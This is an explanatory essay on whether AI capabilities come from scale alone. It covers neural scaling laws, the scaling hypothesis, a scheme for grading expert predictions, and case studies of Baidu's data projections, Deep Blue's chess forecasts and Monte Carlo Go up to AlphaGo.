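# Does capability follow from scale alone? The track record of expert claims

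## What does it mean to say that a capability follows from scale alone, and how can the claim be graded?

A scale-alone claim is a prediction that a machine will gain a named ability if its inputs grow while its method stays essentially the same. For neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, those inputs are the computing power used for training, the amount of training data and the size of the model. Researchers call these three inputs scale. Experts have made such claims about chess, translation, image recognition and mathematical reasoning. Other experts replied that the ability required a new idea, and that a bigger machine of the same kind would fail in the same way. Enough years have passed to check many predictions from both camps, though checking them fairly requires some care about wording.

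Most of the vocabulary comes from work on language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition, when the network processes a token. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about four more, so training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this rule of thumb, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still uses it. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained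 in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. With base-2 logarithms, the loss on a token is three bits if the model gave it a one in eight chance, and two bits if it gave it a one in four chance. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which give the loss in nats. Perplexity is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of the loss.

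A loss curve measures only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which comes afterwards and shapes behaviour or skill. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward instead of by imitation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on this second stage, where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A loss curve also leaves out inference compute, the operations that a finished model performs when somebody uses it, for example in a long chain of reasoning before an answer.

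### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, data and parameters. An early systematic study came from the Chinese company Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took good networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, cut each training set into slices that roughly doubled in size, and looked for the best-fitting network at each step. The work used up about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error fell as a power of the amount of data, *m*:

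error ≈ α · *m*^β

Here α is a constant and β is a negative exponent that sets how fast the error drops. Theory had suggested a β of −0.5 or −1. The measured values were mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, with language at the slow end of that range (−0.066 for models that predict words) and images near the fast end (−0.31).

In the same study, better designs moved the curve down without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network, a design that processes text one step at a time, had almost exactly the same exponent on word prediction. If that were true in general, a better design would give a one-time improvement, and further gains would have to come from scale. But Hestness and colleagues said only that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent, and they had tried the networks of 2017. They also expected the power law to hold only over a middle range of data.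 With very little data a network can only guess, and with enough data the error reaches a floor because some of the data is random or wrongly labeled.

Kaplan and colleagues did the same kind of work in 2020 on transformers, the design that nearly all large language models have used since. Their models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. When data is plentiful and only the number of parameters, *N*, holds the model back, they found

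*L*(*N*) = (*N*_c / *N*)^0.076

where *L* is the loss and *N*_c a constant that depends on how one cuts text into tokens. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which is 0.95. So a model with a loss of 3.00 nats goes to about 2.85 after one doubling and 2.70 after two. To halve the loss by this route one needs a model about 9,000 times larger. For compute, split in the best way between model size and data, the exponent is 0.050, and halving the loss takes a million times as much. Progress along such a curve is steady and the bills grow very fast.

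These are empirical fits rather than laws of nature, and the best-known correction came a little over two years later. Kaplan and colleagues advised using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to enlarge the model, making it about 5.4 times larger but training it on only 1.9 times as much data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) drew on over 400 trained models and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The team tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the older advice was wrong because it relied on the early part of unfinished training runs, which made large,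 briefly trained models look too good. The 2022 rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers today often deliberately use far more, since a small model trained for a long time is cheap to run.

### From hardware forecasts to a hypothesis

The idea is older than the formulas. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that research on intelligent machines had stalled for decades for want of affordable hardware, and he put dates on the remedy. His forecasts appear at some length in Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long essay by a pseudonymous writer on technology. In that retelling, a machine costing about $1,000 would have enough power to rival a human some time in the 2020s, and the 2010s would bring affordable systems in the range of a lizard to a mouse. (Elsewhere the same essay has the 2010s at insect level, which says something about how precise the unit is.)

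In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, and then a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes it. His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and the general methods are search and learning. His thesis is about which methods deserve investment as computation keeps getting cheaper. This is not quite the claim that scale is enough, although people often cite the essay for it. In each of his cases, the winning method was different from the losing ones: deep search in chess, statistical models in speech, and neural networks in vision. The essay therefore doesn't support simply enlarging a losing method.

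Gwern's essay went further. It responded to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 used much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was over a hundred times larger. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, an ability nobody had built into it. Gwern took this as evidence that intelligence comes from simple learning units and algorithms applied to varied experience at a sufficient scale.

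Gwern argues for this view by tracing how a language model's loss falls as it learns. A program that knows nothing about English needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5, learning spelling to between 3 and 4, and learning which words tend to appear together to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. People manage about 0.7. A good model is then only a fraction of a bit worse than a person, and that fraction has to account for everything the model still gets wrong, such as who in a story is dead, what happens to ice cream in a freezer, or whether a proof follows. Gwern estimates that always picking the right pronoun for a person, rather than guessing between "he" and "she", saves less than 0.02 bits per character. So if the loss keeps falling, the argument goes, the model has to acquire these abilities,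 because no easier improvements are left.

Gwern also listed good reasons for doubt. There might not be enough text in the world. The model might need to be larger by many orders of magnitude, or it might fill its capacity with more facts and phrases and never learn to reason. One can add that loss predicts single abilities poorly. It is averaged over all kinds of text, so a drop of 0.02 bits could come from better prediction of pronouns or footballers' names. Gwern asked what a further drop of 30 percent would bring, and answered that he did not know and knew of nobody who did.

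He did sketch a successor, with a model a hundred times larger, trained on text, video and robot data, at the core of an agent that learns from rewards and plans ahead. According to an October 2025 note in the essay, this is roughly what happened. But adding planning and reinforcement learning goes well beyond making GPT-3 larger.

### The weak claim and the strong one

Two philosophers, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separated what the enthusiasm had run together. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss on unseen data falls as a power law of training compute. The strong one is that new cognitive abilities emerge as the loss falls. (Gwern uses the same two adjectives for something else. His "strong" hypothesis is that one scalable design is enough and only needs enlarging; his "weak" one, which he attributes to DeepMind, is that researchers must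 still find many separate algorithms, each of which will then scale.)

The weak hypothesis fails if somebody spends more compute and the loss stops falling, but no result could refute the strong one as its supporters usually put it. The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin adopt a common definition on which an ability is emergent if it appears sharply, going from almost no performance to almost full performance, and if nobody could easily have predicted when. Because the strong hypothesis predicts new abilities without predicting when they will appear, a larger model that gains one confirms it, while a larger model that gains none doesn't refute it, since the ability may appear at the next size. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin contrast this with cognitive science, where researchers also speak of emergence but try to explain abilities that people are already known to have.

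Their second criticism is that some of the sharp jumps come from how the tests are scored. A model that gets more and more digits of a sum right will score zero on a test that demands the whole sum, until it gets every digit right. When other researchers rescored arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jump disappeared. But if the underlying abilities grow smoothly, researchers could in principle forecast them, and a strong hypothesis without the clause about unpredictability would be testable after all. Consistent with this reading, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers publicly register in advance which ability they expect and at what scale, and use several measures.

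They also call the weak hypothesis uninteresting on its own, since nobody would care about loss if it had no connection with ability. That judgement has held up less well. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its own models since 2022, and its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, holds that the many methods in use today are mostly "*harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. This is close to the strong claim, but it doesn't specify which abilities will follow or when.

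The same figures show how easy it is to misread the weak claim. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from 13 OpenAI models that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times faster. This acceleration doesn't by itself support the weak claim, because the figures track loss over time, while the power law relates loss to compute. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the power law gives yearly drops that get slightly smaller. A sevenfold acceleration therefore means that compute suddenly grew much faster, or that something other than quantity changed, such as the training method or the share of program code in the data (OpenAI measured the loss on its own code), and the dates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

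### How to grade a claim

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection applies to the general hypothesis, but not to individual predictions that are definite enough to grade. To grade one, a reader first establishes from its wording what ability the speaker predicted, and at what scale or by what date it was supposed to appear. The reader then checks whether the ability appeared, and what had changed in the system by then besides its size.

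Suppose someone had said in 2015 that a recurrent network would translate contracts as well as a professional once it was trained on a hundred times more text. That claim could receive one of five grades.

- *Held*: the ability arrived, and more scale with essentially the same method brought it. Somebody trains the recurrent network on all that text, and the contracts come out right.
- *Held with added methods*: the ability arrived and scale was necessary, but other changes contributed materially. The extra text turns out to be indispensable, and so does a new training objective.
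- *Arrived by another method*: the contracts come out right, but not by the route the claim named. Perhaps a different design manages it with the old amount of text.
- *Not arrived*: the text has grown a hundredfold and lawyers still find mistakes on every page.
- *Cannot be graded*: the claim was only that translation would "improve a lot", or nobody ever tried the experiment, or the date lies in the future.

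Most of the general statements on the previous pages fall in the last group, *cannot be graded*. Moravec's dates, at least as Gwern reports them, are for hardware, and there is no agreed test for whether a program is as clever as a lizard. Sutton's essay is about the past and names no future ability. Gwern's strong hypothesis is open-ended. Kaplan and colleagues forecast that loss would keep falling smoothly as models grew. In Gwern's comparison, GPT-3 continued the curve for several further orders of magnitude, with a design that was by then two years old. As a claim about predicting text, and up to that size, the forecast *held*.

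The second and third grades are the hardest to tell apart, because the difference depends on whether scale was necessary. Settling that would take two experiments, the new method at the old size and the old method at the new size. The second is rarely run, because once a better design exists, there is little reason to spend millions on the worse one. Gwern says recurrent networks "probably would've worked" in place of the transformer, only at greater cost. The equal slopes that Hestness and colleagues measured in 2017 lend this a little support, though at sizes far below GPT-3's. It is still a guess, and many verdicts about scale rely on similar guesses.

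Reasonable people also disagree about what counts as scale, and usage has changed. Around 2020 "scaling" meant more parameters, more text and more compute. Since then people have applied the word to cleaner data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the time of use. If all of these count, scale explains nearly everything and the claim becomes uninteresting. A workable rule is to count a change as scale only if it changes nothing but the amount. By this rule, more text of the same sort is scale, while worked solutions that somebody has written or checked for training are a new kind of data, and so a new method. The shift from Gopher to Chinchilla is an awkward case because it changed only quantities, and so counts as scale, but depended on a better understanding of how to divide compute between parameters and text.

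Gains from inference compute can likewise come from scale alone or depend on new methods. A chess program that runs unchanged on a faster machine searches more positions, which is scale in the plain sense. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor observe in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from the end of 2024, that enlarging models had been exciting because one "merely" had to increase data, size and compute. Gains from inference compute depended on a long list of techniques that worked for some problems and not for others, and early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 needed special training to use the extra computation at all. So the first ability that came from longer reasoning came with a new method. Whether later gains from the same method count as scale has to be judged case by case.

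Claims are also hard to grade because the usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of items for comparing systems, which is nearly always narrower than the ability in the claim. Narayanan and colleagues call capability a construct "highly sensitive to how you measure it". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give the example of the IQ of 150 that journalists reported for GPT-4. An IQ test is thought to measure something general because people's scores on different reasoning tasks correlate. Language models' scores lack that correlation, so the number has no clear meaning. The fairest policy is probably to grade each claim as it was worded. If the claim named a test, the result on that test settles it, but if it named an ability such as "understanding", a high score on one benchmark is evidence that doesn't settle the claim.

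Finally, the claims that survive to be graded are not a representative sample. People remember bold predictions that came true and confident ones that became embarrassing, but they forget sensible ones, such as that error would fall by a tenth. Speakers also have motives for what they say. Narayanan and colleagues note that the heads of AI companies talked up scaling while they were raising money for it. They suggest a systematic study of every prediction that prominent insiders made over ten years. Without such a study, we can't use the share of famous claims that held to estimate how often such claims hold, though we can still learn from the cases how they go right or wrong.

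### A worked example: the Baidu projections of 2019

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) made a prediction explicit enough to be good practice for grading. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, they collected target accuracies for five tasks from experts and earlier studies, then used the curves from the 2017 study to calculate how much data and how large a model each target would require. In the table, "recurrent" covers several related designs.

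| Task and kind of network | Error at the time | Target | Growth in data | Growth in model | Projected parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words (recurrent) | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100× | 23× | 23.8 billion |
| Predicting characters (recurrent) | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971× | 456× | 146 billion |
| Translation (recurrent, with attention) | 28% of word pieces | 12% | 750× | 90× | 18.9 billion |
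| Speech recognition (recurrent, with attention) | 9.5% of characters | 4% | 33× | 6.6× | 727 million |
| Image classification (convolutional) | 19.4% of images | 5% | 81× | 12× | 732 million |

For words, the error has to fall to 2.48/3.37, or 0.736, of its old value. With an exponent of −0.066, the data must grow by a factor of 0.736^(−1/0.066), or about 100. Model size grows as the 0.68 power of the data, so it must grow by a factor of 100^0.68, or about 23. The same calculation with the paper's exponents also reproduces the figures for translation and images. For speech it gives about 20 rather than 33, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

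Because these exponents are small, the projections are very sensitive to them. A more serious problem is that the formula behind the 2019 projections has no floor, although the 2017 study had said that every real curve ends at one. The 2019 authors chose their two language-modelling targets because they lay near the estimated lower bound for English, below which no predictor can go. The curve can be expected to flatten near that bound, so the multipliers for language are more likely too low than too high.

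Hestness and colleagues also estimated how long the training would take. On a single chip of the time, one pass through the data would take about three months for images or speech, about 84 years for word-level language models and about 9,600 years for character-level ones. They concluded that the training might soon be feasible for images and speech, but that language would need significant innovation beyond the existing ways of spreading work over many chips.

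The growth came first in language, and the table predicted the size of language models remarkably well. GPT-3, in 2020, had more parameters than the largest model in the table. By 2022, training data had also passed the projection. The projected character model needed 3.4 trillion characters, and Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is nearly 6 trillion characters at the average of about 4.2 per token in the text collection that Kaplan and colleagues used. Only compute still fell short. The projected model would need 6 × 146 billion × 3.4 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times what Chinchilla used.

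The forecast was about recurrent networks, but the models that reached these sizes were transformers. The 2019 paper had warned that changes in model structure are very difficult to predict. Nobody seems to have trained a recurrent network of the projected kind with 146 billion parameters, and the results published for the large transformers are on other tests. The loss figures from 2026 don't help, because OpenAI's are for its own code. Images come closest to a fair test, because researchers did later train larger convolutional networks on far more pictures. But those pictures and labels were not simply more of the same data set.

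The projections were that certain networks, at certain sizes, would reach certain error rates. For language that experiment never took place, so the grade is *cannot be graded*. The sizes were about right and large language models became very capable, but that isn't enough to grade the projections *held*.

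## Did faster search alone make computers champions at chess and Go?

Chess was an early numerical test of the claim that capability follows from scale alone. Scale here means inference compute, which let the same program look further ahead. By the 1980s, engineers could measure how many positions a machine examined each second and how strongly it played, and predict how much stronger a faster machine would be. Matches against the world champion in 1996 and 1997 then tested those predictions.

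### How a chess program searches

The program considers every move it could make, every reply to each, and so on, which produces a branching tree of positions. The tree soon grows too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops after some number of plies (a ply is one move by one player) and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, a formula that counts the pieces (one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop) and adds or subtracts something for features such as an exposed king. The program then works backwards, giving each earlier position the score of the best position it can reach from there if it is the program's turn, or the worst if it is the opponent's.

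Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, put the number of moves in a typical position at about 38, so each further ply would multiply the work by about 38 if the program examined every move. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning reduces that factor to about six, roughly the square root. Once the program finds one reply that shows a move is bad, such as capturing the queen for free, it can drop that move without examining the other replies.

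Searches can also stop in the middle of an exchange. A program that looks exactly eight plies ahead may count the knight it wins on the eighth and miss that the opponent takes a piece in return on the ninth. Nearly all programs therefore follow captures beyond the normal limit until the position is quiet. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, cites an early measurement in which this addition was worth four extra plies. It multiplies the computation by two to four, whereas searching four more plies in the ordinary way multiplies it by up to a thousand. So even in the period remembered for brute force, one change of method could improve play as much as a several-hundredfold gain in speed.

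### What a ply is worth

In chess ratings, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 76 percent. In the 1970s the program Chess 4.5 moved to a supercomputer ten times faster than its usual machine and played more than 200 points better. This was a clean test of scale because the program was the same. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, cite it as part of the evidence that faster hardware was the most effective way to improve a program.

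Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured the effect more systematically. He and Joe Condon had built Belle, a special-purpose machine that searched about eight plies and in 1982 became the first computer to play at the level of a US national master. Thompson played copies of Belle against each other in twenty-game series, with one copy searching deeper than the other. The copy that searched four plies scored 16 out of 20 against the copy that searched three. At shallow depths, a further ply added about 200 rating points and needed about six times the speed. That is a little over two and a half doublings, so each doubling was worth about 77 points (Hsu and his co-authors round this up to nearly 100). With only twenty games in a series, the figure for any single ply could easily be off by 100 points.

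Thompson found that the gains from deeper search began to taper off seriously beyond eight plies. But according to Hsu and colleagues, two faster machines of the late 1980s, Carnegie Mellon University's Hitech and Deep Thought, both played well above what the Belle curve predicted for their speed. Their results suggest that the taper Thompson found didn't apply to chess machines in general.

It is hard to say why the later programs escaped the tapering, as the 1995 paper admits. Perhaps Thompson had not optimised Belle for greater speed. It may have helped that the later programs searched selectively, following some lines much further than others, or perhaps deep searchers need different chess knowledge in their evaluation functions. All of these are differences in method, not just speed, so the later programs' results don't show that a faster Belle would have escaped the tapering too. The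 computer-chess researcher Heinz later ran a self-play experiment with one program, Fritz 6, at depths from 5 to 12 plies, and found diminishing returns at 95 percent statistical confidence. As the depth grew, the deeper-searching copy won less often and drew more often. Thompson was probably right that returns diminish when only the depth changes.

### Two forecasts of a champion

Deep Thought, which began as a graduate students' project, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988. Ten months earlier, a journalist had asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether that could happen before 2000, and he had answered "No way." By 1990 most of the team had moved to IBM and were planning a successor that would examine about a billion positions a second, 1,333 times as many as Deep Thought's 750,000. If searching each extra ply takes six times the work, that speed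 is enough to search about four plies deeper. At 200 rating points per ply, the successor should play 800 points above Deep Thought's rating of about 2600, or at about 3400, which would have been 500 points above the highest rating Kasparov had reached.

In their 1990 article, Hsu and colleagues suggested that speed alone "might well" make their machine stronger than any human in history. By the end of the article they were a little more cautious. They expected speed alone to make the machine only a serious challenger to the champion, and relied on "a long list of other planned improvements" to win, perhaps as soon as 1992.

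Kasparov disagreed. He granted that searching a billion positions a second might be enough to beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" (Anatoly Karpov was the previous champion.) He argued that the very best players could prepare to exploit a machine's special weaknesses. He had some evidence for this, since he had easily beaten an experimental version of Deep Thought in a two-game match in 1989.

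When the IBM team made a new estimate in 1995, they put a number on this objection. Deep Thought had been about 350 points weaker than Kasparov in 1989. But Kasparov had studied its games beforehand, which could have been worth another 200 points to him. To make up 550 points at 200 a ply takes 2.75 plies, which they rounded up to three. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second, so a machine equal to Kasparov would have to search

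6 × 6 × 6 × 700,000 ≈ 150 million positions a second.

They assumed that the gain per ply would hold up at greater depths. The result depends heavily on that gain. At 250 points a ply, the same calculation without rounding gives 36 million positions a second, and at 150 points it gives 500 million.

### The matches of 1996 and 1997

IBM's machine, by then called Deep Blue, lost a six-game match to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. A revised version won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) gives the details of both machines. The table also shows the score each forecast implies at the machine's actual speed (for 1996, the middle of the range), with the rating difference converted into expected points.

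| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second | 50 to 100 million | 126 million on average in long searches |
| Features in the evaluation function | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |
| Score implied by the 1990 forecast | 4.6 of 6 | 5.0 of 6 |
| Score implied by the 1995 estimate | 2.8 of 6 | 3.3 of 6 |
| Actual score | 2 of 6 | 3.5 of 6 |

The 1990 line was too optimistic. It made the 1996 machine a clear favourite, but the machine lost. The 1995 estimate, which differs mainly in the 200 points for Kasparov's preparation, is close to both results. The 1997 machine typically searched nearly 200 million positions a second in quiet positions, so the estimate's figure of 150 million is within Deep Blue's actual range.

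The agreement may be partly luck. If Deep Blue had lost one of the games it won in 1997, Kasparov would have taken the match 3.5–2.5. Hsu calculates a performance rating of 2875 for the machine, against Kasparov's 2815, but adds that six games are too few to take this very seriously. The forecast of 3400 also can't be compared directly with 2875, because the forecast used American ratings and Hsu's figures are on the international scale. Kasparov's American rating was about 2900.

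Deep Blue was more than a faster Deep Thought. Its 1996 match against Kasparov was level after four games, but Kasparov then found its weaknesses and won the last two easily, much as he had predicted. Hsu commented that computation speed alone "apparently didn't suffice". For the rematch, the team prioritized chess knowledge over speed. They judged the search good enough, left the code that divided it among the processors largely unchanged, and spent most of the time between the matches on a new evaluation function.

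The team added many of the new features to correct particular mistakes from the 1996 games or from practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who worked with them. One group of features concerned rooks behind their own pawns. A pawn normally blocks its rook, but if the pawn might soon capture something and leave the file, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it would get for an open file. According to Campbell and colleagues, this was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Benjamin and three other grandmasters prepared a book of about 4,000 opening positions by hand, and the programmers adjusted the feature weights between games.

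Deep Blue also searched some lines much more deeply than others. It looked at every line to a depth of about 12 plies but followed sequences of forced moves to as many as 40. Much of the software for these extensions came from an earlier machine and was used in both matches. The 1997 chips added some simple extensions in hardware and a way to discard irrelevant moves near the end of a search. The extensions typically made Deep Blue's ordinary search two plies shallower. By Belle's figures, that is equivalent to losing 400 rating points or searching 36 times more slowly, but the team thought the extensions were worth it.

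By the Belle rule, going from 75 to 126 million positions a second is worth about 60 points. The computer's results improved by about 180 points between the matches, from 2 out of 6 to 3.5 out of 6. The remaining 120 points came from better chess knowledge, Kasparov's form or chance, and six games are too few to separate these causes.

In early 1997 a hardware fault allowed a better-controlled comparison by slowing a single Deep Blue chip to between 7 and 14 percent of its normal speed, about the same as the fastest commercial program on a PC. The team played it against two of the best commercial programs, and it won all ten games. Hsu infers, at about 95 percent confidence, that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger at equal speed, though he adds that much of this advantage came from repeatedly exploiting the same few weaknesses.

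The 1990 forecast that speed and a list of other improvements would produce a world champion *held with added methods*, though the machine came five years late and ran at about an eighth of the planned speed. The same article's bolder suggestion, that speed alone might be enough, *cannot be graded* because nobody ran the 1990 Deep Thought at a billion positions a second. The estimate of 150 million positions a second also *held with added methods*. Kasparov was right that a champion could exploit a machine's weaknesses, but wrong that this would always save him.

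Chess programs have since improved far beyond Deep Blue, and no human has a realistic chance against a leading one today. Much of that improvement came from better software. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* collects ratings that show Shredder 9 had passed the best humans by 2005 on a PC with a 1,200 MHz processor. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need to execute about 8 trillion instructions a second to match the sustained work of Deep Blue's chips, and the PC could execute less than a thousandth of that.

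### Brute force for Go

After 1997, sceptics pointed to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. A typical position offers over 200 moves, and nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function. In chess one can begin by counting pieces, but a Go stone is worth counting only if the opponent cannot eventually capture it, and finding that out may take a long search.

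In 1999, Hsu suspected that Go might be out of reach for some time. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that "brute force, basically", the method behind Deep Blue, could produce a world-champion Go machine within ten years. His gut feeling was that searching a trillion positions a second would be enough.

He had an argument for each difficulty. Alpha-beta pruning cuts the number of moves a program must consider at each turn to about its square root, and a newer technique, null-move pruning, cuts it to about the fourth root. With null-move pruning, the program tests what would happen if it passed its turn, and if its position is still good after a shallow search, it stops examining that line. For Go's 200 moves, the fourth root is below 4, while a chess program with alpha-beta alone has to consider about 6 moves per ply. A machine no faster than Deep Blue could therefore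 look 12 plies ahead in Go too.

Evaluating positions would use the extra speed. Hsu estimated that judging which stones were safe might require searching between a thousand and a million further positions for each one the program wanted to score, provided the program could store and reuse the results of local fights. He expected hardware gains of about a hundredfold each from a better chip, from combining 480 of them, and from ten more years of progress in manufacturing. Together, these would make a machine about a million times as fast as Deep Blue, well above his figure of a trillion. His claim about scale depended on both pruning and the reuse of results working in Go.

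Go programmers doubted this. Shriver (2007), in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, started a discussion of the article on their mailing list. Several of them had already tried null-move pruning, and Erik van der Werf reported that it made his program's search tree much smaller but its play consistently weaker. Don Dailey thought this was because threats in Go are indirect and distant, so a shortened search misses them. Every player knows that a single black stone in the middle of an empty board can survive, but Eric Boesch bet that nobody would manage to prove it by search within five years, even with a computer. Others objected most to Hsu's hunch that a new technique based on random games would not play a significant role on the full board.

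### Random games and their limits

That technique, Monte Carlo tree search, came into use around 2006 and doesn't use an evaluation function. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, three researchers who worked on Go programs, explain it in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*. The program picks a promising position in its tree and plays a random game from there to the end, choosing moves for both sides. It then updates the count of wins for every position on the path that led there, adds one new position to the tree and starts again. If random games after move A end in a win 73 percent of the time, and those after move B only 54 percent, then A is probably better. As the counts grow, the program plays more of its random games, called playouts, from the moves that are doing well, but it still occasionally tries neglected ones.

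Strength therefore seemed to depend on how many playouts the hardware could run. On 7 August 2008 the program MoGo, running on 800 processor cores of a Dutch supercomputer, beat the professional Myungwan Kim by 1.5 points. MoGo had a nine-stone handicap, meaning nine free moves at the start. The American Go E-Journal (2008) quotes Kim's estimate that MoGo played like an amateur of "two or maybe three dan", a strong club player.

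Bob Hearn of Dartmouth College used this result to make a forecast. One of MoGo's programmers had told him that doubling the computation gave a 63 percent win rate against the original version. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn estimated that this was worth about half a stone, so a whole stone would take four times the computing power, or about four years of progress. Kim thought a game with eight stones would be hard for him. Removing all eight, at four years each, would take 32 years, until 2040, and require about 65,000 (4⁸) times the supercomputer's power.

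Hearn acknowledged that his estimate was optimistic in assuming that the 63 percent would continue indefinitely, and pessimistic in assuming that nobody would improve the technique. He guessed that improvements might shorten the wait by a decade. Someone who replied on the list thought that faster growth in hardware, larger supercomputers and better algorithms would bring it closer to ten years.

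Two years later, researchers who included MoGo's developers showed the limits of the optimistic assumption by playing the program against a copy of itself with twice as many playouts (Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues, 2010, *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*). The last column converts the full-board results into rating points.

| Playouts per move of the weaker copy | Wins for the doubled copy, 9×9 board | Wins for the doubled copy, 19×19 board | Gain on 19×19 |
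|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 90.5% | about 390 points |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 84.5% | about 295 points |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 80.2% | about 245 points |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 58.5% | about 60 points |

On the full board, doubling the number of playouts added about one-sixth as much strength at 256,000 playouts as at 1,000. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because a program usually gains less against people or different programs than against itself. Published experiments also tend to use few playouts, since using many takes a lot of computation, so they measure the range where each doubling helps most.

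In some positions, more playouts did not help. In a capturing race, two groups of stones surround each other, and the first to run out of free neighbouring points is captured. Beginners learn to tell who will win by counting these points. Bourki and colleagues gave MoGo a position in which it had already won the race and the right move was elsewhere on the board. MoGo chose a good move every time with 1,000 playouts, but only 58 percent of the time with 30,000.

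The researchers mainly blamed bias. Players in a random game, or playout, don't count free points, so they often lose races that correct play would win. Running more playouts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. The researchers also tried adding a separate solver for the races. In the same position at 30,000 playouts, one way of using the solver cut the share of good moves from 58 percent to zero, and no setting they tested made the program stronger overall.

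Progress was nevertheless faster than Hearn's rate for a while. By 2014, a program called Crazy Stone had convincingly beaten a top professional with a handicap of only four stones. That was a gain of five stones in under six years, when faster hardware alone should have added one or two. The comparison is loose because it rests on single games against different professionals. Programmers had meanwhile made the random games less random by adding small stored patterns and a preference for obvious replies. Schaeffer and his co-authors still rated the programs as strong amateurs on the full board and wrote that progress had slowed.

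### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), which announced the program, noted that experts had expected such a program to be at least ten years away. David Fotland, who had written Go programs for decades, told Scientific American that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

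AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks. A policy network estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each move, so the search could concentrate on a few of the 200 or more possibilities. The policy network learned first from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then by reinforcement learning, playing against earlier versions of itself. A value network estimated directly who would win from a given position, providing the evaluation function that nobody had been able to write by hand. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout, so it depended much less on the biased random games.

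DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's networks, without search, played about as well as the best earlier Monte Carlo programs. It also reported that in the match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, even though Go has far more possibilities than chess. Hsu's plan had instead called for evaluating thousands of times more positions than Deep Blue.

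Scale still mattered, because training needed many example positions and a lot of computing power. But learning an evaluation from data is a different method from searching faster with the old one, and the comparison with chess suggests why Go needed it. Hsu thought Deep Blue's evaluation function probably judged a single position no better than an average amateur. In chess that was good enough for a deep search to correct its errors. In Go the available evaluation functions were so poor, or so slow to compute, that extra search soon improved play too little to be worth the computing time.

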